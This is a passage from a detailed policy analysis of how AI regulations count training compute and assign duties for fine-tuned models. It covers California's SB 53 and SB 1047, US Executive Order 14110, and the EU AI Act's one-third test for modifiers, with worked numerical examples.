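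Before SB 53 became law, *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, made a similar complaint on behalf of base developers. It points out that a developer must publish a new report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but that the bill did not specify who has to have modified it. A base developer may not know about an unrelated company's changes and, if the weights are open, may not even know who made them. The post asked for a sentence clarifying that such changes create no new duties for the base developer, but the enacted section on transparency reports does not include one. The worry seems somewhat exaggerated, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and a base developer does not deploy a model that someone else has modified and released.

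*Out of Control* also reads "frontier developer" narrowly and concludes that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. In reply, a reader quoted the sentence on the original training run and asked why that compute wouldn't count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise says the threshold covers cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. That supports calling the model a frontier model, but it does not settle whether the company that last modified the model is responsible for it.

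The narrow reading fits the wording better. If a company could always treat the original run as its own, the condition that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute would add little to the definition. The narrow reading also matches the legislature's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

The Department of Technology has to consider in its recommendations whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A rule that depends on a base model's undisclosed compute makes both difficult.

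### The gap in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which the US president issued in October 2023, had a similar threshold but no sentence on later training. Its reporting duties applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The developer with runs of 9 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 would have had to report only if "trained" referred to both runs rather than just the first.

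The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions in more detail, which was a chance to close the gap. But according to *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, the Commerce Department's proposed rule applied to companies that conduct "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Unless "training run" had a special meaning that included later fine-tuning, the proposal would have replaced an unclear rule with one that counted each run separately, and neither of the developer's two runs would have been large enough.

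California's legislature later used almost the same words for its threshold in SB 53 and added the sentence on later training.

### Counting fine-tuning only above 15 per cent

One way to close the gap was to make the American threshold cumulative, like the EU's. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this would go too far, because fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training and is too common for regulators to track it all. When they wrote, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They regard fine-tuning as effectively retraining when it uses more than 15 per cent as much compute as training the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate", and would count it only then.

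The figure of 15 per cent comes from a calculation about a model's loss, or error in predicting text. Pistillo and Villalobos use data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how loss falls as training compute rises. In those data the loss varies by about 1 per cent through chance alone (one standard deviation), so it has to fall by about 2 per cent before one can be 95 per cent sure that the model has really improved. They assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. If *r* is the factor by which compute increases, then:

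r^(−0.15) = 0.98

r = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An increase of 14.4 per cent is therefore the smallest that produces a detectable improvement, and they round it up to 15.

The arithmetic is correct, but a detectable improvement is not the same as a new ability, let alone a dangerous one. The formula also describes general training, while fine-tuning often uses data chosen for a particular purpose and can achieve much more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that greatly improved performance with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would count the reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero but probably not that used to train OpenAI's o1-high, even though o1-high made large gains on science questions.

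The calculation also assumes that more training could in principle reduce the loss to zero. The Chinchilla paper's own formula has a floor, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable however good the model is. Suppose this floor makes up four-fifths of the loss. A 2 per cent fall in the total is then a 10 per cent fall in the part that training can reduce, and the calculation becomes:

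r = 0.90^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.0

On this assumption, a detectable improvement takes twice the original compute, not 15 per cent more. The real figure depends on the model, but the choice of 15 per cent has much weaker support than the derivation suggests.

The 15 per cent cut-off could still be reasonable for administrative purposes. In the earlier example, the second run of 1.5 × 10^25 is 16.7 per cent of the original 9 × 10^25, so all of it counts and the model crosses the threshold. If the second run had used 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4 per cent, none of it would count, and the official total would stay at 9 × 10^25 although the true total was 1.03 × 10^26. But the undercount is limited. A base model at or below 10^26 FLOP with at most 15 per cent of uncounted fine-tuning has a true total of no more than 1.15 × 10^26, and the EU tolerates larger errors than that in its estimates.

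The words "in the aggregate" are essential to the rule. A developer could start from a model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it three times, each time using 14 per cent of the original compute, for a true total of about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. If a regulator judged each round separately, none of the fine-tuning would count. Together, the rounds come to 42 per cent of the original compute, so all of the fine-tuning counts.

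One of the paper's examples does not follow from the rule. Pistillo and Villalobos write that, with a cut-off of 15 per cent, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would come within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15 per cent to 1.5 × 10^25 gives about 1.7 × 10^25, roughly a sixth of the threshold. A model that crosses the threshold with 15 per cent of extra training must start from at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos may have taken 15 per cent of the threshold instead of 15 per cent of the model's compute.

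The mistake affects their argument that regulators could enforce the rule because fewer than ten developers in the world had models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the rule as written, a smaller base model could also cross the threshold if its developer trained it for long enough afterwards. The real limit on the number of developers is the cost of 10^26 operations in total, about $100 million by the estimate that the paper cites. At the time no known model had used that many operations, so enforcement would still have been manageable.

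The 15 per cent rule makes most sense for outside companies that modify a model, because they may not know the base model's compute and have few resources for compliance. A developer adding up its own runs already has the records. For that developer, the EU's running total is simpler and has no sudden jump at 15 per cent.

### Wording against deliberate splitting

Run-splitting means deliberately dividing one training effort so that no single part crosses a threshold. A developer can spread the work over time or among several companies or sites. Each rule has wording that prevents some of these splits.

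| Wording | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Cumulative" (EU AI Act) | Training spread over time | It does not specify whose training to add |
| "On behalf of the provider" (EU guidelines) | Training by contractors | A related company that claims to work for itself |
| "Any subsequent fine-tuning" (SB 53) | Later training by the same developer | On the narrow reading, training by any other company, including affiliates |
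| "In one instance or in the aggregate" (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Repeated rounds of fine-tuning | Rounds that together stay below 15 per cent |
| "Any AI model training run" (US Commerce proposal) | A single large run | Two or more smaller runs |

Splitting over time is the easiest kind to prevent. The EU's rule sets no time limit on the total, so slow additions count as much as fast ones. If a provider starts with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 every three months, the total reaches exactly 10^25 with the eighth update and exceeds it with the ninth, a little over two years after the model was finished. By then the model may be well behind the frontier. The provider can use this to argue that the model doesn't belong in the top class, but the provider still has to notify the Commission.

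The European Commission treats a company that hires a contractor to develop a model, and then places that model on the market, as the model's provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Corporate groups are more difficult. If one subsidiary trains the base model and a sister company continues the training, the sister company might claim to be an independent modifier, which would be subject to a separate, more lenient test. The Commission decides such cases individually and may consider, among other factors, who controls the model's weights. If the parent company controls them throughout, that would count against the claim.

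SB 53 defines affiliates as companies under common control, but uses the definition only to add up revenue. A developer with $300 million in yearly revenue and an affiliate with another $300 million is a large frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. But if the developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the affiliate adds 2 × 10^25, the law has no rule for adding up their compute. The narrow reading that protects Airbnb would also protect the affiliate. The legislature could fix this without burdening unrelated companies by counting affiliates' compute the same way as their revenue.

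Splitting a training run among sites does not change the legal total, because neither the EU nor California takes account of where the chips are, but it can make the run harder to detect. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could spread very large training runs over many smaller sites, so regulators cannot rely on spotting large data centres. Better definitions won't solve this, since the existing ones already cover such runs. Regulators would need other evidence, such as company records or reports from employees.

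Lawmakers in other fields have dealt with splitting for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together any transactions they know a customer made on the same day. Deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money is legal. In EU merger control, several transactions between the same parties within two years count as one, and the size test generally includes the revenue of each party's whole corporate group. American merger rules let the authorities disregard arrangements used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal.

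AI rules are stricter than bank cash-reporting rules because they have no time limit. This is reasonable, since earlier training stays in a model's weights, while last month's deposit doesn't affect the size of today's. But AI rules are weaker because developers report on themselves, whereas banks report their customers' cash. The AI equivalent would be to require cloud companies to report large training jobs, although this would not cover developers that own their chips.

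Neither the EU's lifecycle and notification rules nor SB 53's definitions include a clause against arrangements meant to avoid the threshold. Such a clause would cover unforeseen ways of splitting a training run. But a regulator would have to prove the purpose, and developers often have ordinary reasons to train in stages, such as testing an early version or waiting for more chips. The Commission can place a model that falls below the threshold in the top class without proving purpose, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. SB 53 gives California's authorities no such power over individual models.

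## When someone else modifies the model: the EU one-third test

The EU's running total covers only training by or for the model's provider. When an independent company trains the model further, the European Commission has to decide whether that company becomes a provider too. The AI Act's preamble mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a modified model counts as new. The Commission therefore wrote its own rule, the one-third test, into its July 2025 guidelines.

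### The test step by step

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has modified someone else's general-purpose model can work through four questions:

1. Is the company independent of the original provider? If it works on the provider's behalf, its training joins the provider's running total and the test doesn't apply.
2. Does the company know how much compute went into the base model, or can it estimate this? If so, its limit is a third of that amount.
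3. If it can do neither, does the base model carry systemic risk? The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22.
4. Did the modification use more compute than the limit? If so, the Commission normally considers the company the provider of the modified model.

Independence is hard to judge when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, an online interface to the provider's model. The customer chooses the training data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission assesses such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If it is decisive, the customer has no duties and the compute counts towards the provider's total. The AI Office's later answers to frequent questions also link responsibility to the level of modification and to operational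 control over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The base model's compute is often easy to estimate for open-weight models. A company can get the number of parameters (P) from the downloaded file, and if the developer has published the number of training tokens (D), the company can estimate the compute as 6 × P × D. A company that fine-tunes a closed model may not know either number.

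Both sides of the comparison use the update count if the base model is ordinary, and the cumulative count if it carries systemic risk. This rule favours companies that modify ordinary models through reinforcement learning. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the update count was 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the cumulative count was 3.5 × 10^23. If the base model took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and used no private synthetic data, the limit is about 2.7 × 10^23. The modifier stays below the limit only because the compute used to generate its training material doesn't count.

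### The standard behind the number

The European Commission's standard is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an indicative criterion for applying it. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls the standard the core test and the one-third figure a rule of thumb. The Commission took the idea for the standard from its Blue Guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

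In principle, then, a company could become a provider with a modification that used less than a third of the original training compute, or avoid becoming one with a modification that used more. The guidelines give no example of either. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 20 per cent as much compute as pre-training, yet it more than quadrupled the model's score on a mathematics competition. An outside company that had done the same training would have reached only three-fifths of the limit, although most people would call the change in capabilities significant. Additional general pre-training can change a model much less. In the formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a third more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by only about 4 per cent.

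The Commission's public explanations leave less room for judgement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the guidelines, states the rule just as absolutely. A company that used 31 per cent of the original compute could point to these statements if the AI Office later judged its modification significant.

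The guidelines and the FAQ do not bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice could decide that a lighter modification is enough to make a company a provider, or that compute is the wrong thing to measure. Until then, the Commission will assess each case under its own guidelines.

The AI Act uses a different comparison for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is "substantial" if the assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that general-purpose systems generally lack this kind of baseline. That may be one reason the Commission chose a test based on compute.

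For high-risk systems, CERRE accepts numerical thresholds as an aid, but warns that they should not interfere with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technique over another. The one-third test does favour some techniques, because a company that improves a model with a small amount of very good data, or by connecting it to tools, stays far below the limit, while one that achieves the same improvement through long training may exceed it.

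### What a new provider has to do

If the base model is ordinary, the new provider's duties are limited to the modification. It must document what it changed and which data it added. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the added data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the provider publishes its model under a free and open-source licence and meets the other conditions for that exemption, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

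The original provider keeps its own duties, so two companies may have to comply for what users see as one model, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

The duties are much heavier if the base model carries systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, so its new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, including risk assessment.

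The guidelines don't specify whether this risk assessment covers the whole modified model or only the change. Assessing only the change would make little sense, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, comes from its base training and later training together.

A modifier may also have to comply before the original provider does. Providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that the rules seem to apply to a third party that has significantly changed such a model since 2 August 2025, with respect to the modification. For up to two years, a modifier could therefore be documenting its changes to a model whose original documentation doesn't exist yet.

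### Why the limit depends on the base model

The European Commission explains the relative limit by the way training compute grows with a model's size. Training on a given amount of data takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would therefore allow far less additional data for a large model than for a small one. With a relative limit, the number of parameters (P) cancels out. If D is the number of tokens used to train the base model and M the number used to modify it, the modifier exceeds the limit when:

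6 × P × M > (6 × P × D) / 3

M > D / 3

A modifier of a dense model exceeds the one-third threshold if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a base model trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, the limit is about 4.4 trillion, whether the model has one billion parameters or 100 billion.

The test treats models of different sizes equally, as the Commission intended, but not models with different amounts of training data. Suppose two models with 10 billion parameters each were trained on 2 trillion and 20 trillion tokens respectively. Training either one on another trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 50 per cent of the first model's original training compute and 5 per cent of the second's, so a company that does this becomes a provider only if it modifies the first. This difference is defensible if the same data changes a heavily trained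 model less, which seems plausible for more of the same kind of text but less so for training in a new skill.

The relative limit also allows a lot of additional compute when the base model is large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outside company could use up to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without exceeding the limit. A model trained from scratch with that much compute would be presumed to carry systemic risk.

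The Commission expects a modification that reaches the one-third threshold to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to the companies that build on it, and to involve enough data to raise copyright questions. It also considers that the provider of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. These reasons support having a limit, but they would support a quarter or a half equally well, and the Commission doesn't derive the figure of one third from data.

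### How the draft differed

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, consulted the public on an earlier version. The draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, also used one third, but applied it to a legal threshold, not to the base model's compute. The law firm Orrick misses this difference in *EU Commission* (2025), which describes the threshold as unchanged.

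| Situation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider modifies an ordinary model | Provider above a third of 10^22 FLOP | Provider above a third of the base model's compute |
| Outsider modifies a model with systemic risk | Full duties above a third of 10^25 FLOP | Full duties above a third of the base model's compute |
| Base model is below 10^25 FLOP, but the total is above it | Full duties if the modifier knows, or should know, the base model's compute | No specific rule |
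| Original provider trains its own model further | A new model above a third of the relevant threshold | Always the same model |
| Modifier's risk assessment | Covers the modified model anew | Scope not specified |

For large models, the final limit is far higher than the draft's. Under the draft, an outsider modifying an ordinary base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have become a provider after using about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or fewer than 6 billion training tokens if the model has 100 billion parameters. Under the final guidelines, the limit for the same model is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 800 times higher. The draft's limit would have brought many routine projects under regulation, so there was a good case for changing it.

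The Commission also dropped the draft's rule for adding the two companies' compute together. The AI Office had included the rule because otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks of a model that crossed 10^25 FLOP only when a second company modified it. The original provider didn't have to, since its own model was below the threshold. The Commission didn't explain the change in the final guidelines, and the AI Office's reason for the rule still holds.

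The rule had a serious flaw. If the base model took 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company that added 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6 per cent, would have taken on the full duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission could have avoided this by requiring the added compute to be at least some share of the base model's, such as a tenth, as well as requiring a total above 10^25 FLOP.

### A modification just below a third

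Dropping the rule changes the outcome in the earlier example of two companies, where the second adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31 per cent, to a published base model of 8 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The second company would have had the full duties for systemic risk under the draft, but it isn't a provider under the final criterion.

If the company adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it has used 34 per cent of the base model's training compute and becomes the provider. The guidelines apply the systemic-risk duties to modifiers whose base model was already classed as having systemic risk, which this one was not. But the Commission's annex includes the compute behind reused weights in a model's cumulative count, so this model's count is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP and the AI Act's own presumption should apply. An extra 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2 per cent of the total, therefore takes the company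 from having no duties to probably having all of them.

Estimates of the base model's compute can easily be off by more than that. If the modifier is allowed to use the Commission's 30 per cent margin for its estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The true limit would then be between 1.9 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24, and nobody could be sure whether the company was above or below it.

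With a single modification, the gap is fairly narrow. An outsider who adds at most a third of the base model's training compute can push the total above 10^25 FLOP only if the base model took at least 7.5 × 10^24, and the total cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25.

The Commission has two ways to close this gap in an individual case. It can set aside the one-third criterion and find that moving a model into the presumed top class is a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider. This seems the best use of the case-by-case assessment, although it is hard to reconcile with the FAQ. Alternatively, the Commission can designate the modified model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But a designation puts duties on the model's provider, so the Commission would first have to settle whether the modifier is a provider,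 which it isn't under the one-third test.

### Chains of modifications

The gap widens when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a developer publishes a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A coding company adds 1.9 × 10^24, bringing the total to 7.9 × 10^24, and publishes the result. A medical company then adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25.

The coding company's share is 1.9 / 6, or about 32 per cent. The medical company's share depends on which model counts as the "original", a term the guidelines don't define for chains of modifications. If the original is the model the medical company started from, its share is 2.5 / 7.9, also about 32 per cent, and neither company becomes a provider. If the original is the developer's base model, the medical company's share is 2.5 / 6, or 42 per cent, and the medical company becomes a provider.

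The wording allows both readings, but comparing with the developer's base model fits the test's purpose better. The test is meant to show whether a model differs so much from what its provider documented that someone new should be responsible for it. The coding company never became a provider, so nobody had to document its version. The last documented model is therefore the developer's, and the final model's total training compute is 73 per cent higher than that model's.

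The choice makes a large difference in longer chains. Suppose a model starts at 10^24 FLOP and each company adds as much compute as the test allows. If each company compares its work with the version it received, the total grows by a third each time and passes 10^25 FLOP with the ninth company. If every company compares its work with the first model, the total grows by the same amount each time and passes 10^25 FLOP with the 28th. Under either reading, a long enough chain can pass 10^25 FLOP without any company exceeding the test's limit, because the test applies to each company's share separately.

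A single company can raise the same problem by working in stages. If it adds 20 per cent of the base model's compute on three occasions, it stays below the limit each time but uses 60 per cent in total. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether modifications add up over time. It advises companies to track them continuously anyway, because the AI Act counts compute cumulatively and the Commission looks at a model's whole lifecycle. This is sensible, since the Commission would have little reason to treat one company's three rounds more leniently than a single large one. Pistillo and Villalobos avoided the question in their 15 per cent rule by specifying "in the aggregate".

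### When the base model's compute is unknown

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the base model's compute, it has to use the fixed limits, which can be far lower than a third of the true figure.

| Base model | True compute | A third of it | Limit if the compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| With systemic risk | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

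In both cases the limit falls by a factor of 50. If the ordinary model has 100 billion parameters, a company that knows the model's original training compute can train it on about 2.8 trillion more tokens before becoming a provider, while a company that doesn't know can use only about 56 billion. Two companies could therefore make the same modification, and only the one that doesn't know the original compute would take on a provider's duties.

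The fixed limits also produce an odd jump at 10^25 FLOP. If a company modifies an ordinary model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without knowing that figure, it becomes a provider after using 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For a slightly larger model with systemic risk, the limit is a hundred times higher. The jump makes some sense because a company that passes the limit takes on much heavier duties for the larger model. But the company has to know which class the base model is in, and it may not know this if it cannot estimate the model's compute.

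A low default at least gives modifiers a reason to find out the original model's training compute, because the true figure can only raise the limit for any ordinary model above 10^23 FLOP and any model above 10^25 FLOP. But the original provider has that figure and loses little by keeping it secret.

The AI Act doesn't clearly entitle the modifier to know the original model's training compute. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources in the documentation that authorities can request, but not in the documentation for companies that build on the model, which covers matters such as intended tasks, technical integration and training data. Adding the compute figure to that second document would make the fixed limits unnecessary in most cases. Providers that regard the exact figure as a trade secret could publish a rounded one, since the modifier only needs to know roughly what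 a third of it is.

### How close modifications come to the limit

In April 2025 the AI Office assumed that few or no modifications reached even the draft's limit for models with systemic risk, and that none had yet significantly changed a model's systemic risk. In July the Commission wrote that few modifications "may" meet the final criterion, which it called primarily forward-looking. The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

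The few published figures for modification compute as a share of the original model's training compute vary widely. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and its preference training used about 0.001 per cent of the original compute. That stage would have had to be some 33,000 times larger to reach one third. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 20 per cent, but the test didn't apply because DeepSeek was working on its own model. Another developer repeating that training would exceed one third by using about 1.7 times as much compute.

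Reaching a third doesn't require a giant company if the base model is of moderate size. For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^23. At the speed that the Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100 chip, about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, this takes:

(3.3 × 10^23) / (4.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.7 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 187,000 chip-hours

A company with 1,000 chips could do this in about eight days. For a base model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would need about a month.

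Coding companies have a particular reason to train this heavily, because a computer can often check whether a program works and reward the model automatically. Companies such as Cursor, which Curl discussed under California's law, could therefore reach the EU's limit before most other modifiers. If they modify ordinary base models and stay below a total of 10^25 FLOP, they only have to document their changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their data.

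### Who answers for a modification below the limit

Most modifications stay below the limit, and the guidelines don't make clear who is responsible for them. Orrick takes this to suggest that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. The firm sees a possible exception when the modifier releases the model under its own name, because the Blue Guide generally treats a company that does this as the manufacturer.

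Both parts of this reading are doubtful. The Commission limits a model's lifecycle to development by the provider or on its behalf, so another company's changes fall outside it. Companies also commonly release modified models under new names, so if a new name were enough to make a modifier a provider, the one-third test would rarely matter. The more natural conclusion is that nobody has duties under these rules for the modification itself, while the original provider remains responsible for the original model.

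Orrick's practical objection holds on either reading. Fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, and if no one updates the documentation, companies further down the chain will rely on a description of a different model. The AI Act doesn't require a modifier to tell the original provider about its changes, so Orrick recommends that providers' contracts require modifiers to report modifications, allow audits, and pay compensation if their breach leads to a fine.

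Contracts can work for a company that licenses a closed model to known customers, but they are much harder to use with open weights. The AI Act's open-source exemption requires a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute the model freely, apart from limited conditions such as crediting the author and proportionate safety restrictions. A duty to report every modification might disqualify the provider from the exemption. Long chains of modifications are also most likely with open weights, because each company can publish its version for the next to modify.

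The Commission responds to such concerns by arguing that a high limit lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden. This is a reasonable trade-off for small adaptations of ordinary models, but it doesn't address the AI Office's earlier concern about models that pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone assessing their risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

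The one-third test doesn't appear to have changed. The European Commission's page for the guidelines lists the version of 18 July 2025, and none of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act described in *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, concerns modifiers. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when necessary and may amend or withdraw them.

Enforcement has begun, however. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, concludes that the AI Office now expects companies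 to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These could matter more for modifiers than the formal requests do. The AI Office can easily write to the best-known laboratories, but it may learn of a company that has quietly done extensive further training on an open-weight model only from a customer or an employee.

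A modifier that misjudges whether it has reached the one-third threshold could be fined years later. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft rules from autumn 2026 would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The maximum fine is €15 million even for a small company, because the alternative limit of 3 per cent of turnover applies only where it is higher. A company that decides in 2026 that it is at 31 per cent of the base model's compute, just below the threshold, would do well to keep the records behind its estimate of that compute.

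## SB 1047 and other American rules for derivative models

The EU's guidelines leave it unclear who is responsible for a modification below the one-third limit. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have held the base model's developer responsible unless the modification was large enough to shift responsibility to the company that made it. Legislators rewrote the bill's rule on fine-tuning three times between April and August 2024, and each version had a different weakness.

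### Covered models and their derivatives

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) describes two ways to make a "covered model". A developer could train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tune an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. The developer would estimate the cost itself, based on the average market price of cloud computing when the work began.

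A "covered model derivative" is a version that stays closer to the original:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone changed without fine-tuning, for example by connecting it to tools
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP
- a copy combined with other software

The clause on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million in 2024, or $110 million on older chips. At those prices, $10 million bought between 0.9 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A copy fine-tuned with less than that would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The clause would therefore have missed cheap fine-tuning that removes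 a model's safeguards, which a law on derivatives most needs to cover.

Nobody seems to have intended this. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court could also have avoided the literal reading, because the bill called for liberal interpretation and applied to harms that the original covered model "materially enabled", whatever the status of the modified copy.

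### Who answered for a modified model

SB 1047 put its duties on the "developer", meaning whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or through fine-tuning above the fine-tuning threshold. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. If another company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below that threshold, the result is a derivative. The company has no duties as a developer, and the laboratory remains responsible.

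The laboratory had to be able to shut down the model and had to report safety incidents, but only for copies it controlled. Other duties covered every derivative, including those made by unrelated developers. Before release, the laboratory had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. It also had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

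If the company had instead added 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $25 million, it would have made its own covered model. It would have needed a written safety protocol before it started fine-tuning, and later it would have had to hire an outside auditor and send a yearly statement to California's attorney general. The laboratory's own protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

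The fines also depended on which compute counted. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the compute "used to train the covered model". At $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, the fine-tuning in this example cost about $25 million and the base model $140 million. The maximum fine for the fine-tuner was therefore $2.5 million if only the fine-tuning counted, or about $16.5 million if the base model's training counted too.

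### How the fine-tuning line changed

| Version of 2024 | When a modified model stopped being a derivative |
|---|---|
| April | Never, however much training someone added |
| 5 June | After fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original model's compute |
| 20 June | After fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| August | After fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP at over $10 million, by one person |

The California Legislature's April draft treated any modified copy of a model as a derivative and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. The main duties applied to covered models that were not derivatives. Under the March version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the original developer also had to impose reasonable requirements on the developers of derivatives. A laboratory that published its weights could therefore have had to guard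 against harm from a model that others had trained much more than it had.

The April wording also let large developers avoid the bill's duties by building on a small model. A company could take a published model trained with 10^24 FLOP and train it with another 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The result was formally a modified copy, so it was exempt as a derivative. The small model's developer had no duties either, because that model was far below the threshold. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a post on an early version, assumed that a derivative was probably a model whose compute had mostly been used by someone else, but asked for a clearer definition.

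The California Legislature added a percentage limit for derivative models on 5 June. These models had been a sticking point in the debate, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The lack of a limit was the biggest problem with the earlier version, according to thezvi, who had suggested much the same fix. The amendment also required original developers to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the limit, which EU law does not clearly require.

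The 25 per cent test lasted two weeks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended bill two days later. The analysis gives no reason for the change. One advantage is that modifiers only need to know their own compute, and the final bill no longer required original developers to disclose theirs. The change also settled the status of heavily fine-tuned models. Under the 25 per cent test, a company that added 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP no longer had a derivative, but it didn't have a covered model either if its count started at zero.

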